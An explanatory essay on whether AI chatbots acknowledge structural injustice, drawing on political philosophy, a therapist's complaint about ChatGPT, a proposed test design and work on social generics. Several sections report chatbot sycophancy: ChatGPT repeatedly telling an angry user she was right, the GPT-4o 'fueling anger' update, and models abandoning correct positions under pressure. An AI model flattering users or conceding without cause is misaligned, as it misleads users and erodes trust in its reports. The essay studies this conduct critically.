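# Whether AI systems acknowledge structural injustice and social inequality in their outputs

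## Structural injustice and what it would mean for an AI system to acknowledge it

Structural injustice is disadvantage that laws, institutions and ordinary practices together impose on a group, often without any one person intending it. Chatbot users raise the subject more often than they use the phrase. They ask ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini why one neighbourhood is poorer than another, whether an employer discriminated against them, or what to do about an eviction notice, and any reply contains some account of how society works. Some critics object that these replies omit or misdescribe structural injustice, while others object that they present a contested theory of society as fact. Judging between these objections requires knowing what the theory holds and which parts of it a reply could state.

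The earliest use of the phrase "structural injustice" that the philosopher Estlund (2020) could find is in the New York Times of October 28, 1971, when Catholic bishops were urging that it should count as a sin. Philosophers who use the phrase today mostly start from the work of the American political theorist Iris Marion Young.

### Young's account

Young (2003) began her lecture *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* with the story of Sandy, a white single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. Sandy has to leave her run-down building in the city because a developer has bought it to turn it into condominiums. She already commutes more than three hours a day by bus, so she looks for a flat nearer to work. A rental agent goes out of his way to help her, but there are few flats near the mall and she cannot afford them. The flats she can afford are so far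 away that she needs a car, and she uses her savings to buy one. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from the mall. The landlord requires three months' rent as a deposit, which is the usual policy. Having spent her savings on the car, Sandy cannot pay it and may end up homeless.

The causes of Sandy's situation lie in the normal working of markets, planning, lending and land-use rules. Nobody in the story has cheated her or broken the law, and Young argues that she is not to blame, since she has a steady job and follows the accepted rules. Nor is her situation bad luck, because a shortage of decent, affordable housing is predictable in a prosperous city where no one invests in non-profit housing on a large scale.

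Young traces how this happens. Many people, including Sandy, think suburbs are more comfortable than city centres, and many of them move there. Their moves bring better schools and shops to the suburbs and drain resources from some city districts, which makes the belief truer and raises the price of the places where Sandy would like to live. Past decisions about highways and rail lines determine which jobs people can reach from their homes. Young professionals who want to move back to the centre give investors a reason to convert buildings like Sandy's. All these people pursue ordinary aims, and no one can trace a tenant's displacement to a particular purchase.

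In the lecture, Young defined structural injustices as harms that people suffer from structural processes in which many others take part. Her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) defines structural injustice more fully. It exists when social processes put large groups "under systematic threat of domination or deprivation" of the means to develop and use their capacities, while the same processes let others dominate or give them a wide range of opportunities. In *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown, eds., 2024), the philosopher Jonathan Wolff points out that the threat is enough, so Sandy suffers an injustice before she sleeps in a shelter. He is less sure that others must benefit, because he would still want to call some processes unjust if they ruined one group without doing anyone else much good.

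Young distinguishes two kinds of responsibility to explain who must act when nobody has wronged Sandy. Courts, and most everyday moral talk, use a liability model, which means finding the agent whose action caused the harm, then punishing them or demanding compensation. Young keeps that model for banks that refuse loans to whole districts and for landlords who let their buildings rot. She thinks it fails for the general shortage of housing, because the causes are too entangled to trace to anyone in particular. For such cases she proposes political responsibility, in which everyone whose actions contribute to the process, including Sandy, shares a responsibility to help change it through collective action. This kind of responsibility is more about finding a remedy than assigning blame.

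One objection is that this makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Young replies that people can set priorities by asking how they are connected to an injustice, how much power they have over it, whether they benefit from it, and how strong an interest they have in changing it.

### McKeown on power

Maeve McKeown, a political theorist at the University of Groningen, thinks Young's account obscures the people who could have acted. Her chapter in Browne and McKeown's collection returns to Sandy's case and examines the roles of landlords and the state. Landlords gain from high rents, and anyone can foresee that high rents will exclude poor tenants. Governments uphold the landlord's right to charge those rents and send officers to carry out evictions, though they could do otherwise. McKeown cites the sociologist Matthew Desmond, who studied evictions in Milwaukee. He reports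 that in American housing courts 90 per cent of landlords have a lawyer and 90 per cent of tenants do not, and that a legal-aid programme in the South Bronx between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86 per cent of cases.

McKeown therefore classes housing deprivation as an *avoidable* structural injustice, because powerful agents can foresee it and could remedy it but fail to. She calls an injustice *deliberate* when powerful agents also work to keep it going because they profit from it. Her example is sweatshop labour, which multinational clothing companies sustain by lobbying and by writing lax codes of conduct for themselves. She uses *pure* structural injustice for Young's original conception, in which nobody foresees the harm and nobody has the capacity to remedy it. She doubts that any real case fits this description, except possibly climate change. She holds the powerful morally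 responsible for avoidable and deliberate injustices, which goes further than Young's shared responsibility without blame.

The philosopher Vittorio Bufacchi accepts her general approach but objects that she takes the meaning of "injustice" for granted and that her idea of deliberate injustice depends on a notion of intention she does not analyse.

This disagreement among theorists affects how to grade a chatbot's replies. A reply that attributed Sandy's trouble to thousands of ordinary choices in a housing market would be faithful to Young, but McKeown could still fault it for leaving out the landlords and the legislature.

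### Four kinds of claim

Suppose Sandy tells a chatbot her story and asks why she cannot find anywhere to live, and it replies: "Shop workers in your city live farther from their jobs than managers do. One reason is that zoning rules keep apartment buildings out of the suburbs where the shops are. That is unfair to people in your position. The city should allow apartments there."

The opening sentence is a disparity claim, a statement that groups differ in some outcome, and census data could confirm or refute it. The sentence about zoning is a causal claim. Evidence can also support or undermine it, but is harder to get because shop workers might live far out for other reasons. "That is unfair" is a moral claim, which a survey of rents cannot prove. The last sentence is a remedy claim, which combines a prediction (that more apartments would help) with a judgement about who ought to act.

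A person can accept any of these and stop there. Wolff separates the steps similarly: a social structure has to exist, it has to cause harm, and the harm has to count as an injustice. For instance, when millions of shoppers switch to buying online, they harm many existing shops, but people will dispute whether the shopkeepers suffer an injustice. Young grants that people can disagree about what causes a housing shortage and how to fix it. In her lecture, she gives her reasons for calling Sandy's situation unjust, then assumes that it is unjust for the rest of the argument. The moral step also depends on what justice is, and *Justice After Identity* (2026) lists many rival answers, including desert, respect for rights, equal liberty, aggregate welfare, material equality and freedom from domination.

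In practice, people conflate claims about the causes of inequality with claims about how to remedy it. Among the MBA students in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025), those who attributed inequality to personal choices and work ethic preferred not to redistribute income, while those who attributed it to educational barriers and discrimination strongly favoured redistribution. A reader who sees a claim about causes may well infer a remedy, even if the text doesn't propose one.

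It is therefore too vague to say that a chatbot "acknowledges structural injustice" without specifying which of the four claims it states. Below, "acknowledgement" means an output that states one of those claims.

### What the critics object to

The simplest complaint is that the reply leaves out the disparity or its social causes. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher, 2026) traces this omission to the usual way of dealing with prejudice in AI, which is to measure how outputs differ between groups and then suppress the differences. A developer faces immediate consequences when a model says something wrong about a group, but the harm from ignoring group membership altogether is diffuse and hard to see. It is therefore safer for the developer if the model treats every user as a generic individual. One result is race-blindness, the failure to take race into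 account even where it matters to a correct answer.

Their evidence comes from interviews Dunivin held with five chatbots in November 2024. Versions of Claude 3 at first resisted discussing social identity and insisted that they should "treat each person as a unique individual". GPT-4o brought up structural inequality in its first reply but then offered few concrete ways to apply the idea. The interviews show that chatbots can leave out structural inequality, but not how often they do, because the interviewer opened by asking about "sociocultural schemas", a phrase that invites a sociological answer, and the models are now two years old.

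Other critics object to individualising answers, which explain a social pattern or propose to fix it only through the behaviour of the people affected. Sandy would get one if the chatbot told her to budget better and be more assertive with landlords. For *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 requests for help from imagined people in more than 80 regions whose options are closed off by law, poverty, custom or illness. These people do not state their limits, but a careful reader can infer them. The researchers had another AI model score the replies of 15 models from 1 to 5, both on grasping the situation and on giving advice the person could really follow. They took this standard from the economist Amartya Sen, who held that a right is worth what a person can do with it.

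Every model scored lower for usable advice than for understanding, by 24 per cent on average. The best, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for usable advice. Among the failures, the researchers found what they call an "individual agency fallacy". For example, when a Pakistani child in hereditary debt bondage at a brick kiln asked for help, models advised him to communicate clearly with his father and practise mindfulness.

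The kiln case is hard to defend, but Iranmanesh and colleagues don't report how many replies were like it, and all the requests were in English. Their scores are also evidence against the simplest version of the complaint about omission, because the stronger models mostly worked out the unstated constraint. And advice to an individual is not necessarily individualising. Someone who asks for help needs steps she can take herself, and Sandy needs a flat this month whatever the city does about zoning. An answer is at fault when it assumes freedom that the person lacks or presents her conduct as the whole explanation.

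A reply that does discuss a disadvantaged group, or what its members report, can still misrepresent them. It might present a circumstance as a trait, so that "single mothers move house a lot" reads as a remark about restlessness. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, suggest one way errors about whole regions arise. Developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, the standard tests that rank AI systems, and several popular ones over-represent men and Western places. Collecting data about the East or the South costs money and does not raise benchmark scores. Branford and Kraft call this an avoidable structural injustice in McKeown's sense, since well-funded laboratories could change it. Their argument is about incentives, and they did not measure what chatbots write.

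The opposite complaint is that chatbots make too many claims about structural injustice and present them as fact. Some researchers treat talk of structure as a political marker. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), a study of how further training can shift a model's ideology, describes one political position as including an emphasis on "systemic/structural explanations for inequality", alongside support for regulation and worker protections. By that measure, the sentence about zoning could count towards a political slant whether or not it is true.

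The four claims help in judging this complaint. If zoning did push up rents near the mall, a reply is right to mention it, regardless of which party the point favours. People on both the left and the right use structural explanations. Wolff recalls the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's account of working-class white Trump voters, who blame their shrinking prospects on a system that favours others, and sums up a common habit of mind as "Structure for me, agency for you." The complaint is stronger when a reply assumes that identifying a cause is enough to establish a wrong. Whether a neutral assistant may call an inequality unjust at all is a separate dispute. Dunivin and colleagues expect some readers to dismiss their case for justice as ideological, so they also argue to those readers that a system that cannot reason about culture and identity will fail at ordinary tasks.

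All these complaints concern how a model describes unfairness, but a model can also treat someone unfairly. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) had models act as gatekeepers and choose between requesters, for example one from the Global South and one from the Global North. A skewed choice there would do harm even if the model never mentioned inequality. The models also gave short justifications, but the required format put the decision first, so the paper does not treat them as explanations of the choice. What a model says about fairness is poor evidence of how fairly it acts, and vice versa. This section is about description and considers conduct only where the two overlap, as when a model gives useless advice based on a false picture of the user's options.

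### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that a developer trains on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. The text includes laws, novels, news reports, sermons and political quarrels, so the model learns many explanations of poverty, some of them contradictory. Next comes alignment training, in which people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, often against written principles, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. At this stage a developer can reward hedging or refusing to generalise about groups. Finally, the developer gives the chatbot a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before each conversation and that users usually do not see.

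AI companies publish some of their aims for their models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the company's rules for how its models should behave. It describes a chain of command in which models should follow those rules along with applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. OpenAI wrote that it did not want models to decide which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society.

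*Justice After Identity* raises the question of whether a model that writes about justice merely averages the opinions in its training text or repeats the universalistic language that later training rewarded. A single reply cannot settle this. Claude's line about treating each person as a unique individual could have come from the training text, the ratings or the system prompt, and Dunivin and colleagues allow that pressures other than efforts to reduce bias may have helped produce it.

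## A therapist's complaint about ChatGPT, and how to test it

In April 2025 a psychotherapist posted a complaint on OpenAI's public forum about a conversation with ChatGPT. That morning a 46-year-old client had cried in her office. The client had vaginal atrophy, a common symptom of the years around menopause, and her doctor's office had told her almost nothing about it. Her friends had never heard of it, and neither had the therapist. The therapist wrote that every American adult knows about erectile dysfunction from the commercials. She asked ChatGPT to help her understand why women are treated like second-class citizens.

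The therapist objected that ChatGPT's replies played down justified anger and left the work of changing things to the people already harmed. She posted only part of the conversation and offered the rest on request, but that part is enough to check her objection reply by reply.

### The exchange

ChatGPT opened with sympathy. It addressed her question in one sentence, saying that women's health, particularly around menopause, "has often been underrepresented in medical education and public awareness." This is a disparity claim. It is also a thin causal claim, because she asked "why" and badly taught doctors give bad care, but ChatGPT did not explain why medical schools neglect the subject. It made no moral claim; it called the client's experience frustrating but did not call it unfair. The remedy it proposed was to keep raising awareness.

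The therapist called this a "shitty response" and asked how to get men, or people in power generally, to care. ChatGPT suggested sharing personal stories, pushing for better education about women's health, supporting advocacy groups, holding respectful conversations and supporting policies for gender equity. All five are remedy claims, and two concern institutions, so the list is not strictly an individualising answer. But ChatGPT addressed every step to the reader and never said that a medical school or health department should do anything.

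Next she asked why we can't just dismantle the patriarchy. ChatGPT called her frustration "completely understandable", warned that change is slow, and suggested channelling her energy into advocacy and education. That suggestion is another remedy claim, and again she is the one who is supposed to act. The reply mentioned "systemic issues" but didn't name a system or anything it does, so this doesn't count as a causal claim.

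She then asked how anyone could do all this while working multiple jobs with nothing left to give. ChatGPT advised setting boundaries, making time for rest, sharing information on social media, finding a support network and backing policies that would provide better resources. Her complaint is strongest here, because she had described people with no spare time and most of the advice required some. The models in *HearsayBench* made similar mistakes, but with users who had not stated their constraints.

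She then stopped asking questions and wrote that she had learned ChatGPT operates from the perspective of a privileged white American man. ChatGPT praised the observation and attributed the problem to training data full of Western, English-speaking and often male-centred writing. This is a claim about what caused the chatbot's behaviour, and it doesn't explain anything about women's medical care. She replied with a long rebuke, accusing ChatGPT of gaslighting and of asking victims to teach their abusers to stop.

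The final reply told her four times that she was right. It also made two new claims. The moral claim was that people "should be furious about sexism, racism, ableism, homophobia", and the causal claim was that balanced-sounding answers often preserve the status quo by making individuals responsible. The reply no longer offered any remedy. Nearly all of it restated what she had just written, and it added nothing about menopause or doctors.

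### Why the admission is weak evidence

That last reply may reflect sycophancy, the well-documented tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users, rather than a confession, since it came after a series of increasingly angry messages. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Participants in their experiments also trusted the flattering models more and preferred them, so developers have little commercial reason to reduce sycophancy.

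The problem was especially bad that month. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on April 25 and began withdrawing on April 28. The updated model was validating users' doubts and "fueling anger". OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies, and its launch checks did not specifically test for sycophancy. The therapist did not name the model version, so the update may not have affected her conversation.

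Newer models still give way under pressure. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one AI model played a mistaken user who never conceded and made a new argument every turn, for up to 25 turns. In one set of 100 conversations, the user asked for advice that rested on a stereotype. The researchers counted a collapse only if the tested model asserted the stereotype in its own voice as a general truth.

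| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 62% |

Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, which may have raised its own score. Across this set and another about factual errors, models weakened their position most often when the user appealed to emotion, on 44.3 per cent of those turns compared with 21.6 per cent for plain pushback. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so some of that gap may reflect when it used emotional appeals. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it usually still contained the correct position when the model abandoned that position in its reply.

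An apology is even weaker evidence, because it often comes with no change of position. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models once on each of a large set of answers. The models validated the user in 85 per cent of the 32,340 replies and kept their original claim in 65 per cent. They also kept it in 59 per cent of the replies that included an explicit apology. ChatGPT promised the therapist it would do better, but she did not ask her original question again, so nobody knows whether the answer would have improved.

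A chatbot can concede bias even when the user only hints at it. In an example from *Chatbot apologies* (2025), Gemini described a surgeon as a tall, lean man. When the user asked why it assumed the surgeon was a man, Gemini began its answer with "You're absolutely right."

ChatGPT's explanation of its own fault deserves no more trust than its apology. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. DeepSeek V4 got 23 per cent of the matches right, compared with a third expected from guessing, yet its average stated confidence was 88 per cent. After learning the correct matches, it named its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. Three texts cannot show how common this is, but they show that a model can describe its prejudices fluently and still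 judge badly. ChatGPT's remark about male-centred training data may well be true, but the model produced it in response to an accusation, without inspecting the data.

The therapist also seems to have found the explanation unsatisfying, since her angriest message followed it. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of which apologies users prefer from chatbots, reports a similar reaction. People generally liked apologies that explained the error, except when the error was a sexist answer. In that case, they saw the explanation as an excuse.

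None of this is evidence against the therapist's complaint, because the simulated user in *SPINE* is wrong by design and she may have been right. But if a model concedes whether or not the user is right, its concession doesn't show that the therapist was right, so the evidence for her complaint has to come from the first four replies.

### The case for the first replies

A distressed person may want help more than an explanation. The therapist asked how to get powerful people to care, and a list of steps answers that question. ChatGPT can advise only the person typing and cannot retrain doctors. Someone who is told only that her trouble comes from centuries of institutional neglect might feel more helpless.

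Caution can also be reasonable, because blunt advice can assume as much freedom as a list of self-care tips. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared advice from four small or inexpensive models with the top-voted comments on 11,565 posts in a Reddit forum about relationships. The models often recognised the same harms as the commenters but were less likely to tell anyone to act on them. On 153 posts where most commenters favoured leaving, the top comments scored 0.87 on an index of language about leaving rather than staying, while the models scored between 0.34 and 0.57. But van Nuenen does not conclude that the commenters gave better advice, because telling a woman to leave assumes that she has money and somewhere to go.

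This defence works for the five advocacy steps, but not for the opening reply or the one about patriarchy. Both of those questions began with "why", and the two replies together contained one sentence of explanation. It also fails for the self-care advice, which ignored a constraint the therapist had just spelled out. The replies were also poor as practical help, because none mentioned treatment for the client's condition or how the client might find a doctor who knew about menopause. ChatGPT could have explained the gap in medical training and offered that help in the same paragraph.

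The therapist's explanation for the replies is less convincing than her criticism of them. She attributed them to the worldview of a comfortable white man, but they also resemble the advice that chatbots of that period commonly gave. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models, including GPT-4o, with human advice-givers on 3,027 personal questions about matters such as romance, fatigue and loneliness. The models offered emotional validation in 76 per cent of replies, against 22 per cent for humans. In 53 per cent, they suggested only coping, reflection or similar steps that would not materially change the person's situation, against 17 per cent for humans. If ChatGPT would have said much the same about a lost friendship, then its answer about menopause reflects a general style of advice rather than a particular view of women, but one conversation is not enough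 to tell which explanation is right.

### Turning the complaint into a test

Researchers could test her complaint by starting from her opening question and changing one thing at a time. They could write 24 prompts on four topics: menopause care, men's shorter lives, poor hospital access in rural areas, and a botched car repair, which involves no disadvantaged group. Each topic would come in a calm, a distressed and an angry tone, with one version in each tone ending "Why does this happen?" and another ending "What can I do?"

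A model's wording is partly random, so one reply per prompt is not enough. Sending each prompt 50 times, always in a new conversation, would give 1,200 replies. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models for solutions to poverty and homelessness in 64 different wordings, also 50 times each.

The comparisons distinguish between the possible causes. If ChatGPT explains rural hospital closures but answers the menopause question with sympathy and self-care advice, the therapist has a strong case that it treats women's complaints differently. If it stops giving explanations whenever the user sounds upset, whatever the topic, it is probably treating anger as a request for comfort. If it gives no explanations even when asked calm "why" questions on every topic, the fault is general.

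Testing her later messages would take a separate experiment with a second turn. After the model's first reply, some conversations would continue with an accusation that it had ignored injustice, and others with an accusation that it had pushed left-wing ideology. If the model apologises equally to both, its apologies tell us nothing about the first reply. The accusations could also range from mild to strong, as the challenges did in Alnasser and colleagues' study, where explicit apologies rose from 22.5 per cent of replies to 42.4 per cent.

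A third group of conversations would continue with a neutral remark, because models also change their answers when nobody objects. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a user merely mentioned having looked at the question again that evening, an early training version of the small model OLMo-3 7B had an average probability of 0.46 of dropping the answer it had supposedly given. The effect of an accusation is the change that follows it minus the change that follows the neutral remark.

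The raters need a coding scheme, a set of written rules for labelling each reply. They would record separately whether the reply states a disparity, a cause, an injustice and a remedy. For a cause, they would also record whether it lies in individual conduct or in laws, institutions and common practices, and for a remedy, who is supposed to carry it out. A claim would count only if the reply states it, so the phrase "systemic issues" alone would not count. Raters would label sympathy and apology separately, to avoid mistaking a warm tone for an explanation. Somebody would also have to check the factual claims, since a reply can name a structural cause and be wrong about it.

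Recording the particular remedy matters too. Peter and colleagues compared models from before alignment training with larger versions from after it. In the later versions the odds of mentioning landlord reform fell about 22-fold, while the odds of mentioning a universal basic income rose about 27-fold. Both are structural remedies, and a single label for "structural" would have hidden the change. (The later models were also bigger, so training may not explain all of it.)

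People would answer the same prompts for comparison, but the results would depend on who was chosen. Reddit users upvote confident answers, a menopause specialist would probably talk about treatment, and a sociologist about institutions, so it would be better to recruit several groups and treat no group's answers as the correct ones. If specialists leave out social causes as often as ChatGPT does, the therapist is asking more of a chatbot than most patients get from a person.

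The raters should not know which replies came from a model or which version of the prompt produced them. They will often recognize a model's reply by an opening that few people would write, such as "Thank you for sharing your feelings so openly." Researchers can remove greetings and formatting, but heavier editing risks changing the claims the raters are looking for.

### What agreement between raters shows

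Suppose two raters read 100 answers and decide whether each one states a structural cause. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Rater B: structural | Rater B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: structural | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Rater A: not | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, so their observed agreement is 0.80. Some of that would happen by luck. Each rater says "structural" 60 per cent of the time, so if they labelled at random at those rates they would both say it for 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the answers, and both say "not" for 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

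κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. People usually call 0.58 moderate. At that level, we can conclude that the raters share a rule to a fair degree, and that a large difference between two models, say 20 per cent structural answers against 70, is unlikely to be due to who did the rating. A difference of five points would be much weaker evidence, because the raters disagree about 20 answers in every 100. With only 100 answers, the kappa is also uncertain, and a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.42 to 0.75.

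Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If both raters had said "structural" for 75 answers and "not" for 5, and again split 10 and 10 on the rest, they would still agree on 80, but kappa would drop to about 0.22. Each rater would be saying "structural" 85% of the time, so they would often agree by chance. A report of such a test should therefore include the full table of the two raters' labels.

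Raters can also reach a high kappa by making the same mistake. Two raters with the same politics, for example, might both see a structural cause in any mention of "society". Recruiting raters who disagree politically would help prevent this, as would agreeing in writing beforehand on how to rate hard cases. ChatGPT's sentence about medical education is a good first case because it states a gap but only implies that the gap explains the client's poor care.

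Alnasser and colleagues got nearly the same figure with real data. Two experts independently labelled 100 replies and agreed 77.5 per cent of the time, with an average kappa of 0.58 across four kinds of label. They almost always agreed on whether a reply contained an apology (0.91). They agreed less on whether the model had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim (0.54), but kappa rose to 0.67 when the researchers merged those four options into "kept" and "dropped". Raters of the therapist's conversation would probably agree quickly that ChatGPT had given in, but argue for longer about whether it had ever explained anything.

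## How chatbots handle general statements about disadvantaged groups

The therapist had asked ChatGPT about women as a group, so any proper answer had to generalise. In linguistics, a *generic* is a general statement about a kind that has no word such as "all", "most" or "some" to show how many members it covers. "Tigers have stripes" is a generic. "Immigrants work low-wage jobs" is a social generic, because its subject is a social group. People use social generics both to spread stereotypes and to report discrimination, so training a chatbot to avoid the stereotypes may also stop it from describing the discrimination.

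Tiffany Zhu (2026), a philosopher at Old Dominion University, examined how ChatGPT-3.5 handled social generics, or general statements about social groups, in *How should AI talk about us? LLMs and social generics*. In conversations between November 2023 and February 2024, the chatbot affirmed some generics, hedged others and refused others, and Zhu could find no consistent standard behind the differences. One of her examples is "women are more likely to get attacked while walking alone at night", which she considers a well-documented social pattern. Her talk *How should AI talk about us?*, at the University of California, Irvine, includes another, the question "Do immigrants hold lower-paying jobs?" Zhu objects that the hedges and refusals are less accurate and less informative than they could be, and that they keep important facts about society from the people who ask.

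Her objection is stronger for the claim about immigrants than for the one about women walking at night. Official US statistics show that foreign-born full-time workers earn less at the median than native-born ones, so a chatbot that declines to answer is withholding a fact anyone can look up. The comparison in the claim about women is unclear. In US and British crime surveys, men have usually reported more assaults by strangers, and women far more sexual assaults. Women may also walk alone at night less often, in which case the totals understate their risk per walk. Some hedging is right here, provided the chatbot explains which comparison holds.

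Zhu's study is qualitative and produced no dataset. She interpreted particular replies, so her examples show that the inconsistency occurred but not how often. Some of it may be chance variation between replies rather than an uneven standard. ChatGPT-3.5 is now obsolete, so her findings may not hold for current models.

### Why a percentage cannot settle it

It is hard to make a chatbot consistent about generic statements, because they can be false when more than half the group fits them and true when far fewer do. Sally Haslanger explains this in *Ideology, Generics, and Common Ground*, drawing on the work of her fellow philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie. People accept "birds lay eggs" and reject "birds are female", although only female birds lay eggs. They accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", though fewer than one per cent of mosquitoes do, and reject "books are paperbacks", though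 more than 80 per cent of books are.

Leslie argues that generics express a very basic way of generalising, which links a kind to properties that matter to us. Some generics describe what is characteristic of a kind, such as the tiger's stripes. A few, such as "barns are red", only report what is common, and people find these less natural. Others attribute something dangerous or appalling to a kind, and these need only a few cases because it is useful to be forewarned. For the dangerous ones, Leslie adds that members without the property must be disposed to have it in the right circumstances. When the kind is a group of people, a few crimes can persuade someone that "they are dangerous" and that the peaceful majority are disposed to commit crimes too.

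Leslie's theory is controversial, as Haslanger acknowledges, but the examples alone are enough to show that chatbots should not judge general statements by whether they are true of most of the group. That rule would forbid saying that women get attacked at night, since most women on most nights are not, and it would permit any stereotype that fit 51 per cent of a group.

### A trait or a constraint

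Haslanger argues that a generic statement about a group can describe behaviour accurately and still mislead listeners about its cause. Someone who hears that tigers have stripes will assume that this is due to something about tigers. She argues that "women are submissive" normally invites the same inference, that women defer because of what women are like. Haslanger grants that women do defer more than men under male dominance, but she attributes this to the social relations in which they live, which the sentence hides.

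Haslanger's discussion of marriage shows how easily this happens. Where the law defines marriage as the union of one man and one woman, it is true that two men cannot marry, and anyone living there is justified in believing it. "Cannot" here describes a legal rule, but over time people may hear it as a fact about what marriage is and stop noticing that a legislature could change the rule. In *The normal, the natural and the good* (2014), she describes generics as slippery because their meaning depends so heavily on context.

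A listener can take "Immigrants work low-wage jobs" to mean that immigrants lack skill or ambition, or that licensing boards reject foreign diplomas and some visas tie workers to a single employer. Both interpretations include the same claim about a disparity, but each adds a different cause that the speaker never stated.

Philosophers disagree about whether the grammatical form of generics, such as "women are submissive", is responsible for the harm they do. In *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?*, Jennifer Saul reports that feminists at conferences had begun to rephrase their own generics, citing Haslanger and Leslie. She argues that there is not yet good reason to treat generics about social groups as especially destructive or to try to eradicate them. Changing "women are submissive" to "most women are submissive" achieves little if the second sentence does as much damage as the first.

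Katherine Ritchie, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, defends social generics as the best way to describe structural violence and discrimination. Many generics are true only if there is a systematic regularity behind them, which is what someone reporting discrimination wants to convey. Generics can also remain true despite counterexamples. "Black applicants face discrimination in hiring" is still true when one Black applicant gets a job, as it should be. The psychologist Susan Gelman (2021), in *Generics in society*, likewise notes that generics help people make meaning as well as stereotype each other.

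Ritchie's defence is convincing for sentences that name the treatment, as "face discrimination" does. It is less convincing for "immigrants work low-wage jobs", where the listener has to supply the cause. A chatbot could often avoid Haslanger's objection by choosing a more explicit sentence.

### What "individuals vary" leaves out

Haslanger recommends denying a misleading generic to block a false inference, such as that immigrants earn little because of what immigrants are like. This doesn't support a chatbot that answers a question about immigrants' pay by saying that one shouldn't generalise because individuals vary. That caveat only blocks the inference from the group to every member of it, which few people make with generics. Nobody who hears that ducks lay eggs, for example, expects drakes to lay them. The caveat may even strengthen the inference that worries Haslanger, because it directs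 attention to differences between individuals.

The caveat that individuals vary also fails to answer a question about discrimination. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for jobs with equally good CVs, and employers interview 300 of the As and 200 of the Bs. Individuals do vary, since 200 Bs got an interview and 700 As did not. But the question is why employers interviewed more As than Bs when their CVs were equally good. The caveat would be just as true if employers had interviewed 300 from each group, so it gives the user no information about whether employers discriminate.

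The caveat is useful when someone is about to judge a particular person. If a landlord asks whether immigrants pay their rent late, the most important thing to tell him is that a group average is a poor guide to the applicant in front of him. He and a student writing an essay on wages might use nearly the same words, and a chatbot that gives both the same reply will fail one of them. (Refusals that depend on how a prompt describes a person are a separate problem.)

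### Remedies and their costs

Zhu evaluates four approaches to improving how chatbots use social generics and concludes that all four have significant tradeoffs. A rule banning social generics would remove many stereotypes, but it would also prevent the chatbot from using the sentences that Ritchie thinks describe discrimination best. Under such a ban, a therapist who asked why women get poor care would get even less explanation than ChatGPT gave.

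Requiring numbers would make replies more precise, but for many questions nobody has collected them, and a number does not identify a cause. Haslanger mentions that the United States imprisons Black people at a much higher rate than any other race. A reader can know the exact rate and still conclude that the reason lies in Black people themselves.

A developer could let a model generalise as people do, but people accept prejudiced generics, and a model that perfectly imitated their judgements would accept them too. Agreement with people is therefore not evidence of fairness. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), which compares models' acceptance of generics with human ratings, cautions that such agreement is not evidence of human-like reasoning either.

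Zhu suggests permitting social generics when the chatbot clarifies their "scope and fungibility". Clarifying scope means saying which immigrants the statement covers, in which country, and when. Things are fungible when one can replace another, so clarifying fungibility presumably means warning against treating members of a group as interchangeable. A reply to the question about immigrants' pay might then be: "In the United States, yes, at the median. The gap is much larger for some groups than others, and many immigrants are doctors or engineers. Some of the gap reflects schooling and English, and some reflects employers who discount foreign qualifications." This reply confirms the disparity the user asked about and explains it without attributing it to immigrants' character.

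There is some evidence that clarifications about scope are needed. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generics about research findings, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek took such sentences to be broader and more credible than laypeople or scientists did. A model that overestimates how broadly a generic in a source applies may repeat the overestimate in its summary. The study's sentences were not about social groups, so the result is only suggestive here.

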